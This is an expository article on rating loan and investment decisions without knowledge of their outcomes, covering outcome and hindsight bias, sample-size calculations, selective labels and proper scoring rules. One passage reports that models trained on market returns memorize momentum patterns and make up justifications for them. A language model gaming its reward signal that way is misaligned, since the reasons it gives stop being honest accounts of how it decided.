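# Outcome-blind labeling protocols for investment and credit decisions

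## Labeling a financial decision without knowing how it turned out

An outcome-blind label is a grader's rating of a decision, made before the result exists or while it is hidden from the grader. Lenders and investors have reason to want such ratings because luck plays a large part in their results. A loan officer can approve a sound borrower who then falls ill and defaults, and a fund manager can buy a weak company the week before a rival's bid raises its price. A reviewer who knows how those decisions turned out is likely to judge the loan officer too harshly and the fund manager too favorably. If the reviewer's ratings are then used to train a language model, the training data will partly reflect luck.

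### Labels, graders and rewards

A label is a rating, preference or score that a grader gives a decision, to judge a person or to train a model. The grader can be a person or a language model. Banks routinely label loans. The *Interagency Guidance on Credit Risk Review Systems*, which the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and three other US regulators issued in 2020, describes a system of independent, ongoing credit review. Clients grade their advisers whenever they pay a bonus or move their money elsewhere.

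Some labels record a decision without judging it. *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (Cheng, Wang and Ghose, 2026) uses public records of US mortgage applications and treats the lender's choice to approve or deny as the correct answer. Repayment cannot have influenced the label, since the lender chose before it could observe any repayment. But the label shows only what the lender did, which may have been unwise.

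Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, distinguishes two kinds of answer key for decisions, one built from the choices of informed judges and one from realized outcomes. Judges are expensive, and the key depends on who they are. Helzner sees a more basic defect in using outcomes, because they depend on how the uncertainty resolved, which the decision maker did not control.

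When the decision maker is a language model, labels can become the quantity that training maximizes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in three parts. Graders first compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. They do this instead of giving scores because, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, scores from people tend to be inconsistent. A second model, the reward model, then learns to assign each answer a number $r$, with higher numbers for the answers that graders prefer. In the usual version the chance that a grader prefers answer A to answer B is

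$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}},$$

so equal numbers mean even odds and a gap of 2 means about 88%. Finally, the developers adjust the language model to produce answers with a high $r$, with a penalty for straying far from the model they started with.

This procedure does not distinguish a preference for good reasoning from a preference for profitable results. If graders know which of two stock recommendations made money and tend to favor it, the reward model will learn that tendency too.

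Developers can also train a model without a reward model. Cheng and colleagues rewarded their model when its verdict matched the lender's. Developers can use market returns as the reward too, but *Trade-R1* (2026) reports that models trained this way memorize momentum patterns and make up justifications for them.

### Two running examples

The first example is a loan of 100 to a borrower with a 3% probability of default (PD), the chance of failing to repay within a stated period, here one year. Suppose the lender earns 5 in interest if the borrower repays and loses the whole 100 otherwise (real lenders usually recover some of it). The expected profit is 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100, or 1.85. *Simulating Eutopia* (2026), a simulation study of lending, uses the same payoff structure, with zero for a refusal.

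Whether to approve depends on the PD and on the two possible mistakes. A bad approval costs 100 and a mistaken refusal forgoes 5. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, give the general rule for a choice of this form: act when the probability of the favorable event is at least

$$p^{\star} = \frac{c_{\text{FP}}}{c_{\text{FP}}+c_{\text{FN}}},$$

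where $c_{\text{FP}}$ is the cost of acting wrongly and $c_{\text{FN}}$ the cost of holding back wrongly. Here that is 100/105, or 95.2%, so the lender should approve any borrower with a PD below about 4.8%. The rule yields a label for the decision from a probability and two costs. Yamin and colleagues trained small language models on labels of exactly this kind, using each model's own stated probability and never the real outcome in the dataset.

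In the second example, taken from laboratory experiments on investing, an adviser divides a client's 100 points between a safe asset that returns 0% and a risky asset that returns +250% with probability 1/3 and −100% with probability 2/3. One adviser puts 15 points in the risky asset, and another puts in 85.

| Decision | Good result | Bad result | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the loan at 3% PD | +5 (97%) | −100 (3%) | +1.85 |
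| Put 15 points in the risky asset | +37.5 (1/3) | −15 (2/3) | +2.5 |
| Put 85 points in the risky asset | +212.5 (1/3) | −85 (2/3) | +14.2 |

The loan nearly always ends well and the risky asset usually ends badly, though both make money on average. A difference that matters more for grading is that the asset's probabilities are exact and known to everyone, whereas the 3% on the loan is somebody's estimate. We cannot tell from the table whether 15 or 85 is the better choice. A client who could not bear to lose most of the money would want the adviser to choose a number nearer 15, and one who cared only about the average would want more than 85.

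### Outcome bias and hindsight bias

Outcome bias means rating the same decision, made on the same information, higher after a good result than after a bad one. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) demonstrated it in students who rated medical decisions and gambles. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) reproduced the effect in a much larger sample and described the unbiased alternative, in which the judge uses only the information the decision maker had at the time.

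Hindsight bias makes a known result seem more predictable than it was beforehand. The classic evidence is Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003). Fischhoff gave people short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as an 1814 campaign by the British against the Gurkas of Nepal, and asked how likely each of four endings had been. Some readers were also told which ending had supposedly occurred. In all 24 comparisons, people gave an ending a higher probability if they believed it had happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Put as odds, being told of an ending roughly doubled its apparent likelihood. In another experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they didn't know the ending, and they still overestimated what they would have known.

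Attempts to repeat that further experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat Fischhoff's work and two failures. The successful one, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, had 890 participants and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. In *Hindsight Bias*, Seda and colleagues (2025) tested 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference between judgments made with and without knowledge of the ending, and only a small effect (0.12) when they pooled all comparisons. So the size of the bias is less settled than the fame of the original study suggests, at least in brief written scenarios with neutral outcomes.

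The two biases can lower the same grade in different ways. Baron and Hershey diagrammed two paths from the outcome to the evaluation, one through the judged probability and one direct. If the 3% borrower defaults, a reviewer who now says the borrower was obviously risky and should have had a PD of 6% shows hindsight bias. It would be outcome bias to accept that 3% was right and mark the approval down anyway.

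Hindsight bias alone could reverse a verdict on this loan. If knowing about a default doubled its apparent odds, as knowing the ending did in Fischhoff's experiments, a 3% probability of default would look like 5.8%, above the 4.8% at which approval stops being profitable. Fischhoff did not study loans, so the 5.8% is a calculation rather than an experimental result, though the effect in those experiments was larger for unlikely endings than for likely ones.

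A client who has the risky asset's probabilities in writing can't sensibly claim after a loss that the chance of winning was really 1/5. If the client's rating of the adviser still changes with the draw, the natural explanation is that the outcome affects the rating directly, not through a revised estimate of the odds. Experimenters who want to isolate outcome bias therefore like gambles with stated odds.

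### Who knew what, and when

Judging a decision by its outcome is only sometimes a mistake. To explain when it is, Baron and Hershey sorted the relevant information into three classes. Actor information is what only the decision maker knew at the time of the decision. Judge information is what only the grader knows at the time of grading, which usually includes the outcome. Joint information is what both know.

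In the loan example, the application form and the credit score are joint information. A remark the borrower made by phone, which the loan officer heard but never wrote down, is actor information. The borrower's default is judge information.

When the decision maker knew a lot that the reviewer does not, the outcome can be a fair clue to that information. A reviewer who cannot find out what the loan officer heard may reasonably suspect, after a default, that it included a warning. The outcome is a stronger clue when the decision maker has a motive to conceal what they knew. Outcomes can also be evidence about the odds in later, similar cases. Baron and Hershey compare this to drawing cards from a deck. The draws are informative if nobody knows how many cards are red, but not if everyone knows that the deck is ordinary and that each card is put back after the draw. The risky asset is like the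 ordinary deck because its odds are known. The loan is closer to the unknown deck, because a run of defaults among borrowers rated at a 3% risk of default is evidence that the ratings are too low.

The case for hiding outcomes depends on how much of the decision maker's information reaches the grader. A complete decision file contains everything the decision maker could have known when deciding, and nothing from later. In Baron and Hershey's terms, it turns actor information, which only the decision maker has, into joint information, which the grader has too. The grader then can't learn anything more from the outcome about what the decision maker knew. In practice, files are rarely complete, and when a file is thin, hiding the outcome removes evidence of what the decision maker knew as well as a source of bias.

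### Four ways to label the two decisions

Rationale grading means scoring the written reasons for a decision against the decision file, usually with a list of criteria. For *PRBench* (2025), a test of language models on professional questions, finance experts wrote true-or-false criteria and gave each a weight between −10 and 10. For *ICBCBench* (2026), experts drafted 100-point scoring guides for financial research reports and a language model did the scoring. On the loan, a criterion might be whether the officer had evidence for the 3% and checked that the interest covers it. On the risky asset, it might be whether the adviser tied the choice of 15 or 85 to what the client said about losses. Because the label depends on what the decision maker wrote, a persuasive writer may get a better label.

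A decision journal is a dated record of a decision, its reasons and its expected results that the decision maker writes before the outcome is known. The loan officer's entry might give the 3% estimate, the grounds for it and the events that would prove it wrong. The adviser's might note that the client will lose the points at risk two times in three. Someone still has to grade the entry to produce a label. The journal preserves the actor information while it is fresh, so nobody can misremember the 3% as 6% after a default. But a reader who knows about the default may accept the 3% and still think less of the officer, and the journal offers no comparable protection against that.

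Scored forecasts use the outcome only to score a probability that the forecaster stated earlier. The loan officer gives a 3% probability of default, and a year later a formula compares it with what the borrower did. If the formula is a proper scoring rule, forecasters get the best expected score by stating their true beliefs. A good forecast still scores badly when a single borrower defaults, so luck averages out only over many loans. In the risky asset example, both advisers would state a probability of 1/3 and receive the same score whatever happened, although one risked 15 points and the other 85. Because the score covers only the stated belief, the decision based on it needs a separate label.

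Simulated distributions replace the realized return with the full range of returns possible under a model. The table above gives a small example. The grader might score each decision by its average return, which favors 85 over 15, or subtract something for risk, which may reverse the order. Either way, the label stays the same whether or not the asset pays off, but it depends entirely on the model. For the risky asset, the model is the rules of the game, but for the loan it includes the assumed 3%. If the true figure were 6%, approving the loan would lose 1.3 on average, and the grader would still label the approval sound.

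### Outcomes that do not exist and outcomes that are out of sight

A grader can be blind to a decision's outcome because the outcome hasn't happened yet. *ValueBlindBench* (Chang, Zhu and Chen, 2026), a study of how language models grade investment rationales, points out that a long-term investment thesis can look wrong for two quarters and prove right over five years. Neither a person nor a language model grading the thesis in its first week can see the result. But nobody can check for years whether the high grades went to the better decisions.

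Alternatively, the outcome is already known and someone withholds it from the grader. A bank can take loan files from 2019, remove the repayment records and give the rest to a reviewer. It can then compare the grades with the repayments as soon as the reviewer finishes, instead of waiting for the outcomes. But even without the repayment records, the reviewer still knows what happened in 2020. Look-ahead leakage is knowledge of later events that reaches a grader or model meant to judge from an earlier date. Language models are especially exposed to it because their training text may describe those later events. Chang and colleagues removed dates and the identity of events from the market data in their experiment, then tested whether the dates could still be worked out.

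In *Simulating Eutopia*, as in real lending, a refused application leads to neither repayment nor default. A lender that labels decisions by their results therefore cannot label its refusals or learn from them which good borrowers it turned away. A grader who works from the decision file can rate refusals as easily as approvals.

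## How much one outcome reveals about a decision

A grader who never sees the outcome loses any information it provides about the decision. For a single loan, this is usually very little, and Bayes' rule gives the exact amount.

### One loan

Suppose a bank has two loan officers. Loans that one of them approves default at 2% a year, and loans that the other approves default at 3%. A reviewer picks up a loan file and thinks either officer equally likely to have approved it. If the loan defaults, the chance that the worse officer approved it becomes

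$$P(\text{worse}\mid\text{default}) = \frac{0.5\times 0.03}{0.5\times 0.03+0.5\times 0.02} = 60\%.$$

If the borrower repays, the same calculation with 0.97 and 0.98 gives 49.7%, almost the same as the reviewer's starting estimate. How far the estimate moves depends on the likelihood ratio, the probability of the result under the worse officer divided by its probability under the better one. The ratio is 1.5 for a default and 0.99 for a repayment, so about 40 repayments in a row are needed to cancel one default.

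A reviewer guessing which officer approved the loan would be right half the time without knowing the outcome. A reviewer who knows the outcome does best by naming the worse officer after a default and the better one after a repayment, which is right 50.5% of the time. Hiding the outcome of one loan therefore lowers accuracy by half a percentage point, even though one officer has 50% more defaults than the other.

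### Thousands of loans

The evidence does accumulate. The standard test for a difference between two default rates has a 5% chance of a false alarm when the officers are equally good. If the bank also wants 80% power, meaning that the test detects a real difference of this size four times in five, the number of loans it needs from each officer is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.02\times0.98+0.03\times0.97)}{(0.03-0.02)^2}\approx 3{,}800.$$

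At that point the better officer would have about 76 defaults and the worse one about 114. An officer who approves 500 loans a year would take nearly eight years to reach that point.

This calculation treats defaults as independent, which they aren't, because a recession or a factory closure hurts many borrowers at once. Tasche (2003), in *A traffic lights approach to PD validation*, worked out how much this matters when a bank checks a forecast PD against the defaults of the following year. In the model, borrower $i$ defaults if

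$$\sqrt{\rho}\,X+\sqrt{1-\rho}\,\xi_i \le t,$$

where $X$ is a shock that all the borrowers share, $\xi_i$ is the borrower's own luck, and the threshold $t$ makes the average default rate equal the PD. The asset correlation $\rho$ sets how much the shared shock matters. A bank with 1,000 loans at a forecast PD of 1% expects 10 defaults. With independent defaults, 15 would be enough to cast doubt on the forecast at the 95% level. With a correlation of 5%, which Tasche thought appropriate for Germany, it takes 24 or 25, and with 20% it takes about 40. Between the 95% and 99.9% levels Tasche's traffic light is yellow, and the bank can't confidently hold the portfolio manager responsible for the excess.

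The same model shows what happens to the 3,800 loans. If $q$ is the chance that two given borrowers both default, the variance of the default rate among $n$ loans in one year is

$$\frac{p-q}{n}+(q-p^2).$$

The first term shrinks as the officer makes more loans, but the second doesn't. For a PD of 3% and a correlation of 5%, the second term alone gives the yearly default rate a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points, which is larger than the 1-point gap between the two officers. The table shows how long the bank needs for 80% power. It assumes that each officer's borrowers face their own shocks, for example because the officers work in different regions, and that each year's shock is independent of the last.

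| Loans per officer per year | Years needed, independent defaults | Years needed, 5% correlation | Loans per officer, 5% correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 38 | 68 | 6,800 |
| 500 | 8 | 38 | 19,000 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 34 | 34,000 |

The bank needs about 30 years, however many loans the officers make. *Estimating Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios* uses a correlation of 12%, the lowest in the Basel II capital formula for corporate loans, and at that correlation the minimum is about 80 years.

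The bank can avoid most of this problem by comparing officers who lend to similar borrowers in the same years, because a shared shock raises both default rates and largely cancels out of the difference. If each officer makes 500 loans a year and the correlation is 5%, the wait falls from 38 years to about 9. The shock does not cancel if the bank compares this year's officer with last year's, or with a fixed standard.

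### Fifteen years of returns

For fund managers, the equivalent of the gap between default rates is the information ratio, which is the manager's average annual return above a benchmark divided by the standard deviation of that excess return. A manager who beats the index by 2% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 4%, has an information ratio of 0.5. That is a good ratio, since funds that can show 0.5 or more typically win the business in professional pitches, according to The Independent.

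The usual test of whether a record could be luck is the t-statistic, and a value above 1.96 counts as significant at the 5% level. Benhamou, Saltiel and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Sharpe ratio*, set out its relation to the closely related Sharpe ratio, which is the ratio times the square root of the number of periods. For a true information ratio of 0.5, the expected t-statistic therefore reaches 1.96 after

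$$T=\left(\frac{1.96}{0.5}\right)^2\approx 15 \text{ years}.$$

Even then, the manager has only a 50% chance of passing the test, since half of all such records will fall below the expected value. Raising the power to 80% means replacing 1.96 with 2.80, which lengthens the required record to about 31 years. Few managers run the same fund in the same way for that long. The square-root rule also assumes independent returns. If good years tend to follow good years, a record of a given length contains less evidence.

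One year of returns is better evidence of a manager's skill than one loan is of a loan officer's. If returns are normally distributed, a manager with an information ratio of 0.5 beats the benchmark in 69% of years, compared with 50% for a manager with no skill. Someone who initially thought the two kinds of manager equally likely would put the probability of skill at 58% after a winning year and 38% after a losing one.

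Judging a manager by individual trades is no faster than judging by yearly results if the manager makes few trades. *On the Boundary of Admission Gates* (2026) checked whether there would be enough trades before testing strategies on 29 Chinese exchange-traded funds. With a minimum holding period of 30 days, each strategy would make at most 13 trades in the training data. Showing an average gain of 1.25% per trade would take 93 trades, and showing a gain of 0.5% would take 576. Comparing whole portfolios would have required roughly 37 years of data.

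The wait is shorter for someone who makes many independent bets. Gencay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation*, concludes that certifying a moderate advantage takes either decades of data or substantial breadth. Gencay also corrects for the fact that people often pick a strategy because its record is good, which the 15-year figure ignores. By the formula Gencay uses, the luckiest of 100 managers with no skill can expect a t-statistic of about 2.5. A client who picks the best of 100 records and tests it as if it were the only one will therefore usually find skill even when none of the managers has any.

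### Loans that nobody made

Declined loans never get an outcome, however long the lender waits. Statisticians call this problem selective labels, because the lender's past choices determine which cases have a result to learn from. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that tests on approved borrowers therefore misstate how accurate a lending model would be for all applicants.

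The same gap distorts the grading of loan officers. At the payoffs in the running example, a mistaken refusal forgoes 5, but this loss never appears in anyone's record. An officer who refuses every borderline applicant will therefore have a very low default rate, no matter how many of those refusals were mistakes.

In the data used in *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026), the online lender LendingClub received 390,644 applications in 2012 and issued 53,367 loans with a known result, so about 86% of the applications have no outcome. Mansouri compared three models for predicting default by their average squared error on the worst 5% of cases. A logistic regression that gave extra weight to defaults was the best of the three on the issued loans but the worst on Mansouri's estimate for all applicants.

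That estimate is also uncertain, because it assumes that refused applicants would have defaulted as often as approved applicants with the same recorded characteristics, and many of them have no approved applicant to be compared with. LendingClub made no loans at credit scores below 660, which covered 180,903 applications. But the uncertainty supports Mansouri's main point that more data of the same kind won't settle the question. In simulations, raising the sample from 1,000 to 100,000 cases narrowed the range of possible values for a model's risk from a width of 0.61 to 0.15. About 0.09 of that width came from the hidden outcomes and would remain at any sample size.

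When Mansouri hid some known repayments and then revealed a well-chosen 16% of them, the estimated ambiguity fell by a median of 61%, compared with 16% for a random choice. A lender can't do this with applicants it has refused, because they have no repayments to look up. It would have to make some loans that it would normally refuse, or rely on a causal model. But an investor who decides against a listed share can still look up its price a year later.

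### The case for looking at outcomes

The argument for blinding has relied on an assumption that favors it. The two loan officers differed only a little, and the reviewer knew by how much. Suppose instead that in one approval out of ten, the officer heard a warning over the phone and left it out of the file. Suppose also that these loans default 20% of the time and the others 3%. After a default, the chance that the officer ignored a warning rises from 10% to

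$$\frac{0.1\times0.20}{0.1\times0.20+0.9\times0.03}\approx 43\%.$$

A blind reviewer would give both kinds of approval the same grade, however long they studied the file. In this case, a single outcome reveals a lot about the decision, and a protocol that hides it protects careless or dishonest officers.

The calculation quantifies Baron and Hershey's point about actor information. They thought a judge who knows only the outcome could reasonably presume that a bad one, such as a space-shuttle accident, came from a bad decision. They used this point against an earlier experiment by Mitchell and Kalb, in which nurses judged a colleague who had left a bed rail down. The nurses held the colleague more responsible if the patient fell out of bed. But a fall might be a sign that the patient had been sleeping fitfully, which the colleague could have noticed and the judges could not.

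Hershey and Baron (1992), in *Judgment by outcomes*, turned this into a general criticism. Outcomes are fair evidence when the judge lacks something the decision maker knew, so an experiment that leaves such a gap can't show that its participants were biased. Lipshitz (1995), in a reply also titled *Judgment by Outcomes*, objected that the criticism relies on a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent, the fallacy of arguing that because bad decisions cause bad results, a bad result must have come from a bad decision. The objection would succeed against a judge who claimed to be certain, but it has less force against one who only moves from 10% to 43%, as Bayes' rule requires.

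The economic theory of contracts gives a stronger argument. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, considers an employer who pays someone whose effort $a$ the employer can't see. The employer sees a result $x$, which depends on effort and luck, and might also use a second signal $y$. Holmstrom proved that a contract using $y$ can make both sides better off if and only if $y$ is informative about effort. The signal is uninformative when the joint probability of $x$ and $y$ can be written as

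$$f(x,y;a)=g(x,y)\,h(x,a),$$

which means that once $x$ is known, the probability of $y$ no longer depends on effort. In every other case the signal has positive value, however noisy it is. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb restate this informativeness principle in terms of the likelihood ratio: a signal has value if and only if it changes the ratio. The principle has had practical influence as well. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* cites researchers who tested whether chief executives' pay is efficient by looking for informative signals that their contracts leave out.

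For a bank, $x$ could be the grade that a blind reviewer gives the loan file and $y$ the repayment record. By Holmstrom's result, an ideal contract would use the repayment record if it contains any information about the officer's care that the grade does not, even if the record is noisy. The 3,800 loans and the 15 years show that outcomes are weak evidence, but under this principle weak evidence should still get a small weight.

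Holmstrom's result doesn't establish how much a signal is worth. It assumes that the signal costs nothing to obtain and use, and that the contract gives each signal its correct weight. A grader who sees a default and marks the officer down far more than the evidence supports is not applying the optimal contract, and may do worse than one who never saw the default. Baron and Hershey found that people gave outcomes too much weight, changing their ratings even when the outcome carried no information.

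The theory also supports filtering out bad luck when its cause is visible. In one of Holmstrom's examples, farm workers should not be blamed when a natural disaster destroys a crop. In another, a machine breaks down and the repairman is paid more if the fault was in a part outside his control. A lender following this advice would record why each borrower defaulted. A reviewer learns less about the loan officer from a default after a sudden illness than from a default by someone whose business was already failing when the loan was made.

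### When using the outcome is bias

These arguments agree on a condition. An outcome is legitimate evidence about a decision if, given everything in the decision file,

$$P(\text{outcome}\mid\text{file, good decision})\neq P(\text{outcome}\mid\text{file, bad decision}).$$

An outcome should change a decision's label only as much as the likelihood ratio justifies, which is the probability of that outcome after a good decision divided by its probability after a bad one. Any further change is outcome bias. If the two probabilities are equal, the outcome should not affect the label at all.

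In the risky asset example, the two sides are equal because the asset pays off with probability 1/3 whether or not the adviser considered the client's needs. For the loan, they are equal only if the file records everything the officer knew, including the phone call. A run of defaults may show that the 3% was too low, but it does not count against an officer who sensibly relied on that figure when it was the best estimate available.

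The condition is hard to apply because the grader has to estimate what is missing from the file. The 43% figure came from assuming that one approval in ten involved an unrecorded warning. If the true share were one in a hundred, the same default would raise the chance of an ignored warning only to about 6%. Helzner accepts outcomes as a direct measure of decision quality only under strong assumptions, such as that the decision maker has proper incentives and enough information to learn the true probabilities. *The outcome effect* (Mertins, Salbador and Long, 2013), a review of accounting research, leaves open the problem of getting evaluators to keep the relevant information in an outcome without misusing the rest.

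One partial solution is to use the outcome to choose which files get a closer look, but hide it from the person who grades them. Holmstrom shows that a signal remains informative if the employer collects it only after a bad result, or only at random, and both cost less than collecting it every time. After a default, a lender could ask the officer about unrecorded conversations, add the answers to the file and pass it to a blind grader. The lender would need to do the same for a random selection of repaid loans, because otherwise the added answers would reveal the default. The officer would still be describing these conversations from memory, already knowing how the loan had ended.

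## Scoring forecasts of default and return with proper scoring rules

Blinding limits the influence of an outcome by hiding it from the grader. A lender can instead score the loan officer's stated probability of default (PD) with a formula chosen in advance, so that the outcome affects the label only through the formula. Nobody has to judge the officer afterwards, so hindsight bias can't change the label. Luck can still change it, by an amount that can be calculated with simple algebra.

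### When honesty gives the best expected score

A scoring rule gives a number $S(P,y)$ to the forecast $P$ when the outcome turns out to be $y$. In this section lower numbers are better, so a score is a loss. Write $S(P,Q)$ for the loss that a forecaster should expect from stating $P$ when outcomes really follow the distribution $Q$. In the definition given by Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, a rule is proper if

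$$S(Q,Q)\le S(P,Q)\quad\text{for every } P \text{ and } Q,$$

and strictly proper if only the honest forecast reaches the minimum. The idea comes from meteorology, where Glenn Brier proposed a score in 1950 that a dishonest weather forecaster could not play.

For a loan, let $y$ be 1 if the borrower defaults and 0 otherwise. The Brier score is $(p-y)^2$, where $p$ is the stated PD. If the true probability is $q$, the expected loss is

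$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=q(1-q)+(p-q)^2.$$

The forecaster cannot control the first term, and the second is zero only when $p=q$. The logarithmic score is $-\ln p$ after a default and $-\ln(1-p)$ after a repayment. The slope of its expected value in $p$ is $-q/p+(1-q)/(1-p)$, which is negative when $p<q$, zero when $p=q$ and positive when $p>q$, so the honest forecast again gives the lowest expected score.

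The absolute error $|p-y|$ looks reasonable but is not proper. Its expected value is $q+p(1-2q)$, which falls as $p$ falls whenever $q$ is below one half, so an officer who believes the probability is 3% would do best to state zero. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, compared proper and improper scores on 16,015 forecasts of air pressure. Each forecast was built from five computer runs that were known to agree too closely, and Gneiting and Raftery looked for the best factor by which to multiply the spread. Four proper scores were best at factors between 1.6 and 2.4. The improper linear score was best at 0.05, which would have made the overconfident forecasts almost certain.

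### The 3% loan

Suppose the true PD is 3% and three officers state 3%, 4% and 10%.

| Forecast | Brier loss if repaid (97%) | Brier loss if defaulted (3%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.0009 | 0.9409 | 0.0291 |
| 4% | 0.0016 | 0.9216 | 0.0292 |
| 10% | 0.0100 | 0.8100 | 0.0340 |

The 10% forecast scores worst of the three on average, and a lender who believed it would turn down a profitable loan. Yet it scores best whenever the loan defaults. The officer whose forecast was exactly right gets a loss about a thousand times larger after a default than after a repayment, so when the score is used to label a single loan, it depends almost entirely on luck.

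Averaging helps, at a rate we can work out. If a share $d$ of the loans default, the average loss of an officer who always states $p$ exceeds that of an officer who always states the true $q$ by

$$(p-q)(p+q-2d).$$

The worse forecaster therefore wins whenever the observed default rate is closer to $p$ than to $q$, which for 10% against 3% means a default rate above 6.5%. The expected gap is $(p-q)^2$ and its standard deviation for a single loan is $2|p-q|\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, so the expected gap reaches two standard errors after

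$$n=\frac{16\,q(1-q)}{(p-q)^2}$$

independent loans. That is about 95 loans for the 10% forecast and about 4,700 for the 4% forecast. Correlated defaults would lengthen both figures, since one bad year can push the default rate past the midpoint for the whole portfolio.

The score is thus fair in expectation but very noisy for any single loan. A bank can reasonably use it to compare officers over hundreds of loans if their errors are large. It has little use as a label for an individual approval.

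### Calibration, resolution and uncertainty

An average Brier score mixes several things, which statisticians separate by grouping the loans according to the stated PD. Suppose $n_k$ of the $n$ loans received the forecast $p_k$ and a share $o_k$ of those defaulted, while the default rate overall was $\bar o$. Then

$$\text{Brier}=\sum_k\frac{n_k}{n}(p_k-o_k)^2-\sum_k\frac{n_k}{n}(o_k-\bar o)^2+\bar o(1-\bar o).$$

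The terms are miscalibration (how far the stated default probabilities are from the observed default rates), resolution (how well the forecasts separate risky borrowers from safe ones) and uncertainty (how hard the portfolio is to predict). Resolution is subtracted because it lowers the loss.

Suppose half the borrowers in a portfolio have a PD of 1% and half have a PD of 5%. An officer who forecasts 3% for everyone is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution, and has an expected Brier loss of 0.0291. An officer who correctly forecasts 1% and 5% has an expected loss of 0.0287. A third officer ranks the borrowers correctly but doubles every figure, to 2% and 10%, and has an expected loss of 0.0300, which is worse than that of the officer who can't distinguish between the borrowers. The third officer's error is easy to correct by halving the forecasts.

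Tiwari (2026), in *CredWise*, applied a repair of this kind to LendingClub loans. Tiwari trained a model on loans from 2007 to 2016, giving extra weight to defaults, and tested it on 56,311 loans from 2018. The weighting inflated the probabilities, and the raw model's Brier score was 0.2157, worse than the 0.1327 from giving every borrower the year's actual default rate of 15.75%. Tiwari then passed the model's output through an S-shaped curve fitted without the 2018 results. This lowered one applicant's PD from 90% to 61% and the Brier score to 0.1273. The curve does not change the order of the borrowers, so all of the improvement came from calibration.

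The remaining margin over the constant forecast is 0.0054, or about 4% of the constant forecast's loss. The stated and observed rates still differed by 0.0585 on average, and this miscalibration alone accounts for at least 0.0034 of the loss.

Scores from different years are also hard to compare because the uncertainty term changes with the default rate. The same model scored 0.1606 on loans from 2017 and 0.1273 on loans from 2018, and the lower score in 2018 came from a smaller uncertainty term. In the 2017 sample, 23% of the borrowers defaulted, so a constant forecast would have scored 0.1777. The model beat that by 0.0171, three times its margin in 2018, though Tiwari had also used the 2017 loans to tune the model.

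Forecasters often report a skill score, which is the improvement over a reference forecast as a share of the reference's loss. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper, so a forecaster can improve their expected score by reporting a probability other than the one they believe. For the Brier score, this gain becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

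A forecaster can also score poorly because it didn't search hard enough for evidence. In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study language models that search for news before they forecast. They divide a forecaster's excess loss into an information gap, from evidence it never found, and a reporting gap, from misjudging the evidence it had. They examined the two gaps by letting one model forecast from the evidence that another had collected. A bank could do the same by having one loan officer forecast default from the borrower's file that another had compiled.

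### Why rare defaults make the choice of rule matter

Forecasters get their best expected score under any strictly proper rule by reporting their true beliefs, but the rules differ in how heavily they penalize a given error. Suppose the true probability of default is 3%, and one officer forecasts 1% while another forecasts 5.5%. Excess expected loss under the Brier score depends only on the distance between the forecast and the true probability, so the 1% forecast does better, with an excess of 0.0004 against 0.0006. The 1% forecast does worse under the logarithmic score, which is sensitive to ratios, with an excess of 0.013 against 0.007. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that such differences in how rules rank imperfect forecasters persist even with unlimited data.

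The reason lies in a result that Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, put at the center of their theory: every proper rule is a mixture of the losses from simple yes-or-no decisions. Imagine many lenders, each with its own cutoff $c$, the highest PD at which it will approve a loan. Following the forecast $p$, lenders with cutoffs above $p$ approve and the rest refuse. The score adds up their mistakes:

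$$\text{after a default: }\int_p^1(1-c)\,w(c)\,dc,\qquad \text{after a repayment: }\int_0^p c\,w(c)\,dc.$$

The weight $w(c)$ sets how much each lender counts. The lender in the running example has a cutoff $c$ of 5/105, or 4.8%, and its losses of 100 and 5 are in the ratio of $1-c$ to $c$.

The Brier score weights all cutoffs equally, so only a tenth of its weight falls on lenders with cutoffs below 10%. The logarithmic score uses the weight $1/(c(1-c))$, which is five and a half times as large at 4.8% as at 50%. The beta family, which Buja and colleagues introduced, lets the user choose the weighting through two numbers:

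$$w(c)=\frac{c^{\alpha-1}(1-c)^{\beta-1}}{B(\alpha,\beta)},$$

where $B(\alpha,\beta)$ is a constant that makes the weights add up to 1. Beta(1,1) is the Brier score up to a constant factor. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, included Beta(2,8) among five rules that they used to train language models. It has 23% of its weight below 10%, but its peak is at 12.5%, too high for ordinary lending. Beta(2,40) suits the running example better, since its average cutoff is 4.8% and 93% of its weight lies below 10%.

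The table shows how many independent loans each rule needs before the expected gap reaches two standard errors, if the true PD is 3%.

| Rule | Loans needed against a 10% forecast | Loans needed against a 1% forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | 95 | 1,160 |
| Logarithmic | 143 | 840 |
| Beta(2,8) | 79 | 1,590 |
| Beta(2,40) | 177 | 1,270 |

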